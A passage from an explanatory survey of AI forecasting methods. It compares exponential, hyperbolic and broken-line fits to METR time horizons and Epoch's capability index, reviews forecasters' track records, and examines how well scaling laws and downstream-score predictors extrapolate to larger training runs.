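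The other dispute was about METR's horizons for 80% reliability. Moss distinguishes a task of typical difficulty for its length from one drawn at random from all tasks of that length. The distinction matters a lot at an 80% success rate because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Moss first argued that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks and overstate performance on random ones about tenfold. METR staff answered that their logistic curve already averages over all the tasks near each length, so it is closer to the random-task definition. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one. Moss conceded that METR does not calculate the typical-task figure, but still doubted that it calculates the random-task figure.

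A statistician who works with METR agreed with the random-task definition, but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's from a similar Bayesian model. The statistician's best guess was that Moss's model counts errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a human timing. Moss puts the effect on forecasts at no more than about a year, but the published dates move by 10 to 20 months, and the line moves most. These shifts are still smaller than the gap between the line and the quadratic at 125 years.

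### Exponential or hyperbolic growth

Another analysis from early 2026, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, seems to contradict Moss, because it gives one accelerating curve 99% of the support. It uses a different measure. METR's human testers also fail more often on longer tasks, so the post defines a human-relative horizon as the task length at which an AI system's success curve crosses theirs. If both curves are logistic, with 50% horizons h and slopes β,

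log(human-relative horizon) = (β log h − β_human log h_human) / (β − β_human).

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, against 98 minutes for the human testers. But its success rate fell faster with task length, and the curves crossed at about 4.5 hours, beyond which the testers were more reliable.

The post compares exponential growth, which has two parameters, with a three-parameter hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. For METR's usual 50% horizon, the exponential had an Akaike weight of 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45, an AICc difference of about 0.4. For the human-relative horizon, the weights were 0.01 and 0.99, a difference of about 9.

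An infinite human-relative horizon means only that the system beats the testers at every task length, and the hyperbola reaches that point on 2 September 2026. METR considers its testers poorly motivated for long tasks, so the post also calculates dates for stronger, hypothetical testers. On METR's fitted curve, the real testers succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks. If they succeeded on 50%, the date would move to 28 December 2026, and at 80% it would move to 16 April 2027. Extending the trend in the slopes instead of the horizons gives a date around 2029.

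Then METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month. Measured against the testers who succeed on half of 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 36 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.

Both numbers follow from the formula. On the scale used in the post, the slope was 0.38 for the human testers, 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The denominator is the difference between the model's slope and the humans' slope. For Opus 4.5 it is only 0.02, so tiny errors in the slopes cause enormous errors in the result. If Opus 4.5 had had a slope of 0.42 and the same 50% horizon, the result would have been about 8 million minutes. At the published crossing point, both curves predict about five successes in a million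 attempts. The stronger testers have a slope of about 0.25, which gives a denominator of reasonable size. These slopes also predate METR's correction of the software mistake that made its curves too flat.

### What an Akaike weight of 0.99 means

The weight of 0.99 means that the hyperbola fitted the human-relative horizons much better than the exponential, even after the penalty for its extra parameter. It isn't a 99% probability that growth is hyperbolic, because the hyperbola was compared with only one other curve. Any curve that bends upwards on a logarithmic scale would get almost all the weight if the only alternative were an exponential, which is straight on that scale.

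Suppose that the logarithm of the horizon follows a parabola and that its growth rate triples over three years of data. The horizon then stays finite at every date. But the best hyperbola of the form A/(t₀ − t)^B has a mean squared error about 35 times smaller than the best straight line's, and it blows up 20 months after the last data point. With little noise, AICc would give the hyperbola a weight close to 1, even though the blow-up is an artefact of the formula. Moss's result for the usual horizon is consistent with this. When the date of the blow-up is a fitted parameter, earlier data can support acceleration without locating that date.

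The post relies more on a theoretical argument than on the weights. AI systems' slopes have been getting flatter, and when they match the human slope, the denominator reaches zero. But a system can pass that point without a sudden gain in ability. The trend in the slopes is also noisy, with an R² of about 0.3 even for OpenAI's systems alone. As a commenter pointed out, a steady change in the slope makes the *logarithm* of the horizon hyperbolic. That curve rises much more sharply than the one the post fitted, so the argument supports a blow-up but not the formula that received the weight of 0.99.

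The small number of data points is another problem. The post leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which is defensible because METR could not run GPT-2 with the same tools as later systems, filled in many of its results as zeros, and measured a stand-in for GPT-3. However, the post keeps GPT-3.5, for which METR also measured a stand-in. The author warns that the weights are quite sensitive to such choices.

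If there were 12 points, the AICc penalty for the third coefficient would be 4.7, as in the earlier example of the line and the parabola. For the 50% horizon, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would then mean that the hyperbola improved −2 log L by about 4.3. The plain AIC penalty is only 2, which would raise the hyperbola's weight from 0.45 to 0.76. The preferred curve for METR's standard measure would therefore depend on whether the analyst used the small-sample correction.

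The points aren't independent either. Every system attempts largely the same tasks, so an error in one long task's human time shifts the horizons of all the strong systems in the same direction. Successive systems from one developer also share methods and data. Deviations from the trend therefore come in runs, and a run at the end of the record looks like a bend. If, as a rough guide, 12 correlated points carry as much information as 6 independent ones, the hyperbola's gain on the human-relative horizon would fall from nearly 14 to about 7, while AICc's penalty for the third coefficient would rise to 30. The exponential would then have the better AICc.

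The Opus 4.5 result doesn't show conclusively which curve is right, although the post predicts that it will strengthen the case for the hyperbola. With the existing human baseline, the blow-up comes nine months early, but with the stronger baseline Opus 4.5 falls slightly below the previous system. Better timings of motivated professionals on long tasks would help more than results from another AI system.

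### One line or a line with a break

A trend can also speed up because something changed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested for such a break in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Systems are tested on different benchmarks, so the index uses all of a system's results to estimate a single ability score. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

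Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 systems from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Epoch fitted one straight line to the records, then two lines joined at a break, trying 5,000 dates for the break. The best was 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The broken line had a lower, and so better, AIC than the single line (43.6 against 48.8) and also a lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). The AIC difference of 5.2 gives odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the broken line.

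Those odds leave out the small-sample correction. Burnham and Anderson would recommend the corrected criterion, AICc, for 17 points and five parameters (counting the noise variance). Using it reduces the advantage from 5.2 to 1.6, or odds of about 2 to 1. Epoch also left smooth acceleration for later work, but it published the scores, so we can add a parabola and see what each curve would have predicted for 2026.

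| Curve fitted to the 17 records | Weight by AIC | Weight by AICc | Forecast for 9 June 2026 | Forecast for 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.06 | 0.20 | 157 | 161 |
| Parabola | 0.21 | 0.37 | 163 | 163 + 8 = 171 |
| Two joined lines | 0.73 | 0.43 | 163 | 169 |
| Actual record | | | 162 | 174 |

Because the parabola accelerates, it adds 8 points in the five months to November, while the single line adds fewer than 5. The parabola and the broken line have nearly the same AICc, and both came within a point of the June record. By November the parabola was 3 points too low, the broken line about 5 and the single line more than 12. The simplest curve was clearly the worst here, but this is a retrospective calculation with one set of candidate curves, and Epoch has since revised the scores slightly.

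Two features of Epoch's test make the break look more certain than it is. The search picks the break date that fits best, so it could have found a good fit by chance even if growth had never changed. Counting the date as one ordinary parameter therefore probably penalises it too little. Epoch also drew 2,000 random resamples of the records, and the broken line scored better on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. A resample repeats some points and omits others, so it contains only about 11 distinct points on average but is still counted as 17, which favours the more flexible curve.

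### What changed in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a backtest instead of the information criteria. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch moved the cut-off forward one observation at a time. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the next six months.

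Two separate lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest, performed best on three of the measures. Reasoning systems, which first came out in September 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. A single line did best on WeirdML, though the data included only about a year of systems from before reasoning systems arrived.

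This is a better test than AIC on 17 points. The backtest shows that a separate line for reasoning systems describes the period well, but not that a forecaster could have predicted the split. The earliest cut-off for the ECI was June 2024, when nobody outside the laboratories could have proposed such a line.

The cause of the break is less clear than the acceleration. Epoch's 90% interval for the break in the ECI is March 2023 to August 2024, which ends before the first reasoning system came out. Epoch found a break in METR's horizons in October 2024, but *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* reports a fit that puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024. Several systems without built-in reasoning lie on that faster trend.

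Agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of the ECI's scale, and that a shared measurement artefact could explain the acceleration in both measures. The spacing affects whether a curve is straight. If ability grows by a constant amount each year, stretching the top of the scale makes the curve bend upward without changing how systems rank. This doesn't affect forecasts of the index itself, but anyone claiming that progress has sped up needs some reason to trust the scale.

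### Forecasts against the record

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a forecast based on a straight line fitted to the scores of 13 record-setting reasoning systems. The line rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning systems. It predicted a score of 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.05. The interval accounts for errors in the scores and scatter around the line, but not for a change in the trend.

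Two record scores have since landed above the line. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra in September, about 3.5 points above the line but inside the interval. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had scored 174. That is 6 points above the line, at the edge of the interval, and about five months earlier than the line predicted.

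A result this high should occur about one time in 20 even if the line is right. Bogaart and colleagues call it a single data point, and Epoch changed how it calculates the index at about the same time, which moved scores by about 1 point on average. Still, two records in a row have been above the line, as we would expect if growth were accelerating again. Extending the non-reasoning line from early 2025 would have predicted about 146, so choosing the right period to fit mattered far more than the 6 points now in dispute.

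METR's time horizons are harder to check. Globaia gives a horizon of roughly 17 hours for April 2026, just past METR's 16-hour limit for reliable estimates. There may therefore be no reliable estimate to compare with forecasts for the end of 2026, even though the horizon is the most widely extrapolated measure in the field.

Forecasters who relied on judgement mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. Only the company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

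| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

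Todd did better on the 80% horizon, predicting 6 hours by the end of 2026, and thinks his own revenue forecast may prove too high. He explains the misses by saying that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between it and the older one. This was a sensible hedge, and averaging did well in the studies described earlier, but here any average of the two trends was too slow because progress matched or exceeded the faster one.

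These outcomes are correlated, so they don't amount to dozens of independent tests. The same surge in mathematics and programming affected several of the benchmarks and helped revenue. A forecaster who was too optimistic about AI in general would have looked accurate on nearly every line of the table, whatever method they used.

### Simple extrapolation and richer models

Richer models are meant to represent what drives progress, such as computing power, researchers and AI's contribution to its own development. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, maintains one such model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compare it with an estimate by METR that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They infer that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months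 earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

The richer model appears to have clearly missed, but the outcome is itself an uncertain estimate. METR would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Other evidence is more favourable to detailed forecasts. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. However, *AI 2027* underestimated earnings, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

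Lifland and colleagues now use both kinds of method to predict when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The richer model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, partly because it includes further acceleration from automation. Nobody can check these predictions yet. Lifland and colleagues chose the simple extrapolations after the surprise, using recent data that already reflected it, so the richer model's earlier miss is not evidence for the simple extrapolations.

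The simple curves have a better public record on the ECI, where scores stayed within the interval of a straight line fitted to the reasoning systems for most of 2026. But the AI Futures model was wrong about the speed-up from AI, which the line doesn't predict, and Todd's forecasters answered other questions at other dates. A fair comparison would fit a simple curve and a detailed model to the same data up to the same cut-off, use both to predict the same quantity, and score their full distributions on several later dates. Epoch's backtest comes closest, but all eight of its candidates are curves in time. The results of 2026 count against extending the slow trend from before 2024, but whether a simple curve or a detailed model is the better replacement will remain unclear until someone includes a detailed model in such a test.

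## Scaling laws judged by fit and by extrapolation

Forecasters who extend a trend by release date must wait for new systems before they can check it. Developers can test a forecast sooner by training a series of small systems, fitting a curve to the results and using it to predict how a larger one will perform. Such a curve is called a scaling law. It usually relates the number of parameters in the network, the amount of training data or the compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), to an error rate or the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average negative log-probability that the system gives to the correct next piece of text.

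People use scaling laws to predict the results of training runs they have not yet done, so a law's practical value depends on how well it extrapolates. But researchers have often chosen between formulas by how well they fit the small runs already completed.

### Power laws with and without a floor

The simplest scaling law is a power law,

L = A C^(−α),

where L is the loss or error, C is the compute, and A and α are fitted constants. On a plot with logarithmic axes it is a straight line, and it falls towards zero forever. A second version adds a floor E that no amount of compute can get below:

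L = E + A C^(−α).

Text is partly unpredictable, so a language model's loss should have a floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted scaling laws with and without this floor to six language models of different sizes from the Pythia series. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by a factor of almost two and made the mean squared error nearly ten times larger.

The floor is often much harder to detect. Suppose a developer trains eight systems with compute evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, and their true error rate is 0.2 + 0.3x^(−0.3), where x is compute divided by 10²⁰. The best-fitting power law without a floor is 0.496x^(−0.154).

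| Compute (FLOP) | True curve, floor of 20% | Best curve without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 41.2% | 41.5% |
| 10²¹ | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| 10²² | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| 10²³ | 23.8% | 17.1% |

Over the range of the eight runs, the two curves never differ by more than 1% of the error rate, but at 100 times the largest run, the curve with a floor predicts 40% more errors than the one without. If each measured error rate has noise of 2%, about what a test of 4,000 questions gives, adding the floor lowers −2 log L by 1.6 on average. That is less than the penalty for the extra parameter, which is 2 under AIC and 9.3 under AICc with eight runs. Both criteria will therefore usually choose the curve without a floor. Its 95% interval at 10²³ FLOP runs from about 15% to 19%, which excludes the true error rate.

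Fitting the floor anyway would not solve the problem. The bend in these eight points is only about 0.8 standard errors from zero, so noise would reverse it in roughly a fifth of samples, making the best-fitting floor zero. In some other samples, the fitted floor would be far too high.

The developer would have to repeat all eight small runs about 18 times before AIC favoured the true curve by 10 on average. A single run at 10²² FLOP, where the curves differ by 12%, would be more informative and use about a sixth as much compute as those repeats.

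Several papers describe the same weakness in general terms. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast with each further order of magnitude of extrapolation, and that estimating the floor adds more uncertainty. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that when several parameter settings fit equally well, the choice of optimisation software determines which one the analyst reports. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that the floor and the curve's shape act as a single degree of freedom, so a fitted floor does not measure the real one.

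### The case for scoring on larger runs

*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) argues that researchers should validate a scaling law by its error on runs larger than those used to fit it. Its main example is an image network pretrained on a large private collection of photographs. The researchers measured the network's error rate on another set of images after it had seen ten labelled examples of each class.

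When power laws with a floor were fitted to the results for up to 500 million training examples, exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 gave almost the same curve over that range. An exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but 0.40 best predicted the errors between 1 and 2 billion examples. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes 18 times as much data with an exponent of 0.24, and less than 6 times as much with 0.40.

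This example has a limit, since Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found the value of 0.40 by looking at the larger runs. It proves that the best fit can mislead, but gives no way to find the better exponent in advance. Their broader comparison is more useful, because it fitted four formulas to the smaller runs only and scored them on the rest. With x for the scale of training, the formulas were:

- M1, a power law: error = βx^(−α)
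- M2, a power law with a floor: error = E + βx^(−α)
- M3, a curve that levels off: error = β(1/x + γ)^α
- M4, an S-shaped curve: (error − E)/(G − error)^a = βx^(−α)

M4 is their own proposal. They fixed G, the error from random guessing, in advance, so M4 has four fitted constants, compared with two for M1 and three for M2 and M3. Its predicted error can stay near G at small scales before falling, and M4 becomes M2 when a is zero. In a simulated classification problem with a known floor, M2 was accurate only after the analyst discarded the small samples, where the system was still close to guessing, while M4 worked with or without them.

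The comparison covered 72 image tasks, 10 measures of translation or language-model loss, and 10 scores on language tasks. M4 extrapolated best on more than 70% of the image tasks. For the five language models, adding a floor to the plain power law cut the error by a factor of 9 to 25, and M4's fourth constant usually reduced it little further. On the 10 language-task scores, which were noisy, the floor did not help, and M3 did as well as M4.

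Extrapolation error was therefore lowest for forms whose constants described something real about the larger runs, not for those with the fewest parameters. However, the test was weak, because the held-out runs were at most twice the scale of the fitted ones. In the invented example above, the two curves differ by less than 4% at twice the scale of the largest run, so a similar test could easily miss a floor that dominates the forecast at 100 times the compute.

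### Broken power laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, went further in the direction of flexibility. Their formula joins several power laws at smooth breaks:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × product over breaks i of [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢfᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the position of a break, cᵢ is the change in slope there, and fᵢ sets how gradual the change is. The formula has three constants without a break and three more for each break. With enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, and an information criterion would penalise this flexibility heavily. It can also describe a score that gets worse before it gets better, which M1 to M4 cannot.

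Caballero and colleagues used the same benchmark, with the same short held-out range. Their formula had the lowest extrapolation error on 69% of the 72 image tasks and 75% of the 20 language tasks, and no rival did so on more than 14% of either group. The table gives typical relative errors, in per cent, for five tasks that show the spread, with the number of fitted constants in brackets.

| Task | M1 (2) | M2 (3) | M3 (3) | M4 (4) | One break (6) |
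|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, large residual network | 12.7 | 12.7 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Translation, 6 + 6 layers | 26.2 | 3.8 | 8.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss of a 1-billion-parameter language model | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Converting units, one example given | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Caltech101 images, large mixer network | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 21.3 |

The first two rows are a serious objection to any rule that prefers fewer parameters, but in the last two, the most flexible formula did worst. Caballero and colleagues also warn that a small number of runs may not be enough. In some of their examples, they fitted a six-constant curve to seven sizes of GPT-3 and accurately predicted the eighth, which was more than ten times larger. AICc isn't defined for six constants and seven points. On many other tasks, the scores varied more from run to run, and seven points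 were far too few.

To choose the number of breaks, they suggest holding out the few largest runs available for fitting and keeping the number whose fitted curve predicts those runs best. This is Busemeyer and Wang's generalisation criterion, with size as the condition that differs between fitting and testing.

### When the data can reveal a break

The sharper a coming break is, the less sign of it there is in small runs. Take a single break with c = 1, after which the error falls by a further factor of ten for each tenfold increase in scale. At half the scale where the break is centred, a gradual break (f = 1) has already lowered the error by a third. A sharp one (f = 0.1) has lowered it by only 0.01%, which no realistic number of runs could detect, even though the two curves are nearly the same again at ten times the scale of the break.

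No formula can predict a sharp break well beyond the largest run, even if it has a parameter for one. Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit with a small network that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall steeply at about 415 training examples. They averaged over a thousand runs at each size, but could extrapolate accurately only if their data included training sets of at least 720 examples. In a noiseless simulation, they still needed data up to 415 examples.

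Real floors and ceilings can be just as hard to use in forecasts before they take effect. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) fitted growth curves to 213 short runs of toy programs that discover mathematical rules. AIC chose a stretched exponential in 49% of the runs and a power law in 16%. In all five runs that lasted at least 200 rounds, a power law that levels off fitted best. Yet a plain power law gave the best forecasts on the toy data, because the short runs ended before growth levelled off and contained too little information to estimate when it would. Including a true term can make a forecast worse when the data barely constrain it, as in the earlier calculation for a single extra term.

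The opposite problem occurs when a sharp break lies well inside the data. Runs from before the break may then be of little use for estimating the slope after it, and an analyst can often drop them and fit a simpler curve to the rest.

### Tests on larger runs since 2025

Recent papers more often report errors on larger runs, and some of these errors are very small. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to networks trained on simulated or recorded particle collisions, using 136 combinations of network size and compute, none above 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The law then predicted the loss of five larger systems, the largest with 113 times as much compute, with a mean error of 0.26% and a maximum of 0.66%. These errors are larger as a share of the loss above the floor, but the result is still strong evidence that a scaling law can work at 100 times the fitted range.

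*Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) fitted a three-constant power law with a floor to the loss of models that make predictions from tables of data. The fit used compute budgets up to 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the test went up to 10¹⁷. On real-world data, the predicted loss was off by an average of 0.011 over four held-out budgets, but it was 0.020 too low at the largest budget, which was the furthest extrapolation.

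The clearest contest between fit and extrapolation involves two laws for language models. Both predict loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. The standard formula, known as Chinchilla, has five constants:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

*Predictable Scale* (2025) tried many combinations of functions and kept the one with the smallest fitting error, a more elaborate law called Farseer. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law with far fewer parameters and tests it on Farseer's own runs. When every law was fitted to the runs that used less compute, the new law predicted the 112 runs that used the most compute with an average error of 0.60%. Chinchilla's error was 3.9 times as large, and Farseer's was also larger than 0.60%.

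Chinchilla is the simplest of those three laws, so neither the law with the fewest parameters nor the one with the closest fit performed best. Near the best ratio of data to parameters, a separate power law for each ratio had a slightly lower error than the new law (0.77% against 0.88%), but it cannot help a developer choose the ratio.

The formula that fits best sometimes also extrapolates best. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) compared laws for training runs that reuse scarce data, and one formula did best both in leave-one-out cross-validation and on runs with more compute. Those extra runs used only twice the maximum compute of the fitted runs, so we would expect the two scores to be similar. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reported a formula that did best on eight of nine data sets under random five-fold cross-validation, but gave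 that result little weight because the held-out runs were surrounded by fitted ones.

### From loss to benchmark scores

A scaling law can forecast the loss accurately without predicting what a system can do. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row. A system that gets each step right 50% of the time succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, and at 90% per step it succeeds on 35%. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like no progress on the task, followed by a sudden jump.

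Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often task scores follow a simple law in the loss. They looked for a straight-line relation between the score and a transformation of the loss, using a formula with three constants. They found this relation in 18 tasks (39%). In the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

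The relation also depended on details of the measurement. When Lourie and colleagues computed the loss on computer code instead of web text, the training data that had looked better for a reading task looked worse. A test of common sense showed an irregular trend in one laboratory's set-up and a clean trend in another's. A test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the second set-up, but only because the systems there covered too narrow a range of losses.

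The 39% figure is the share of tasks whose curves have a certain shape. Lourie and colleagues did not measure forecasting error on held-out larger systems. An S-shaped formula might predict a sudden jump, and a straight line might fail beyond the data. Some of the irregularity may also be avoidable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) does not use loss, and reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed.

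Two newer methods have measured forecasting errors, and both beat standard curves.

- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that has learned from the training histories of many public language models. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks, against 3.56 for logistic curves, and it also worked on families of systems that it had not seen. The network has vastly more parameters than a logistic curve, but it estimates them from many systems at once, like the winning entries in the later forecasting competitions.
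- *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) changes the data. Small systems score close to zero on hard benchmarks, which leaves a curve nothing to fit. The researchers therefore gave the systems hints of varying strength and modelled accuracy as a function of both the hints and the scale. For the largest system's accuracy without hints, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard law.

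The second result is the larger improvement. No formula for the original scores could have produced it, because they contained almost no information about the larger system.

### Six ways to forecast AI agents

Forecasters outside the laboratories often don't know a model's training compute, which they need as the input to a scaling law. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no training compute figure for 19 of 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested whether release dates could be used instead of compute.

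They compared six methods, each of which predicts benchmark scores from either compute or release date. Two methods predict the score directly with an S-shaped curve that has two constants. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure to a benchmark score, which takes four constants in all. The measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two systems' answers, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between systems.

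For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 systems by release date into four groups and moved the cut-off forward one group at a time, predicting the next group at each step. The table gives the root mean squared error for record-setting systems on six benchmarks. An error of 0.1 is 10 percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
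| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting from release date through PC-1 worked best. Models with two more constants than a direct curve predicted better in three of the four comparisons and much worse in the fourth, so the number of parameters was again a poor guide to predictive accuracy. The ranking is uncertain because few systems set records and some test periods lasted only two months.

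Pimpale and colleagues used the runner-up, Elo, for their real forecasts because ratings were available for nearly all leading systems. They made separate forecasts for agents with a simple scaffold (the software that lets a system use tools) and for agents with the best scaffolds available. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the actual scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents for the same benchmarks. The table uses the forecasts for the best scaffolds, except for RE-Bench, where Pimpale and colleagues had results only from lightly optimised agents.

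| Benchmark | Curve's forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for the end of 2025 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert baseline = 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve was 6 points too high on the first benchmark and 16 too low on the second. On RE-Bench, its predicted date for AI systems to beat the expert baseline was around December 2026, about a year too late, although the actual score covers only five of the seven tasks. The actual date was within the 95% interval, but that interval spanned almost eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much help for planning. The survey was much more accurate on RE-Bench and about equally accurate on the other two.

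Errors this large were hard to foresee from the backtest, because it mostly tested forecasts a few months ahead, while the real forecasts extended almost a year. Nearly all the systems used to fit the forecasts also predated reasoning systems. Pimpale and colleagues said that the shift to reasoning might make their forecasts too low, and it probably did on two of the three benchmarks.

They were more accurate about when the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, which they expected around March 2026. In the online discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which kmdupree started that April, a co-creator of the benchmark put the record at 93.9%.

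The forecast date for agents with a simple scaffold was January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a score of 97.0% by September 2026 for Claude Opus 5 with Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold. The forecast was thus at least 16 months too late, though the two simple scaffolds are not identical, and such differences can greatly affect scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits and reran the same systems.

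## Predicting an AI system's answers and conduct in untested situations

Scaling laws and trend lines predict average scores. Someone who wants to give an AI system a particular job needs to predict how well it will do that job, and often how it will behave while doing it. An average score doesn't help much with either. If a system correctly answers 80% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark, someone predicting from that average alone would give it the same 80% chance of answering the easiest question correctly as the hardest.

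### Rating the demands of a task

METR's success curve has one input, the time a task takes a human. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used 19 inputs. Eighteen are ratings of what a question demands. Eleven of these cover general abilities (such as logical reasoning or working out what other people think), five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. A language model gives each rating, from 0 to 5 or more, by following a written guide with examples. The nineteenth input is how hard the answer is to guess.

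Zhou and colleagues gave 19 ratings to each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, then tested 15 AI systems on the questions, from OpenAI's old Babbage to o1. For each system, they trained three predictors of whether it would answer a question correctly. Two were random forests, one using the 19 ratings and the other using an embedding, a long list of numbers summarising the words in the question. The third was a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the text of the questions.

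The table scores each predictor by the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. For new tasks and new benchmarks, the training data contained no questions from the same task or benchmark. All figures are averages over the 15 systems, weighted towards the stronger ones.

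| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks | Calibration error, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 | 0.037 |
| Random forest, embedding | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

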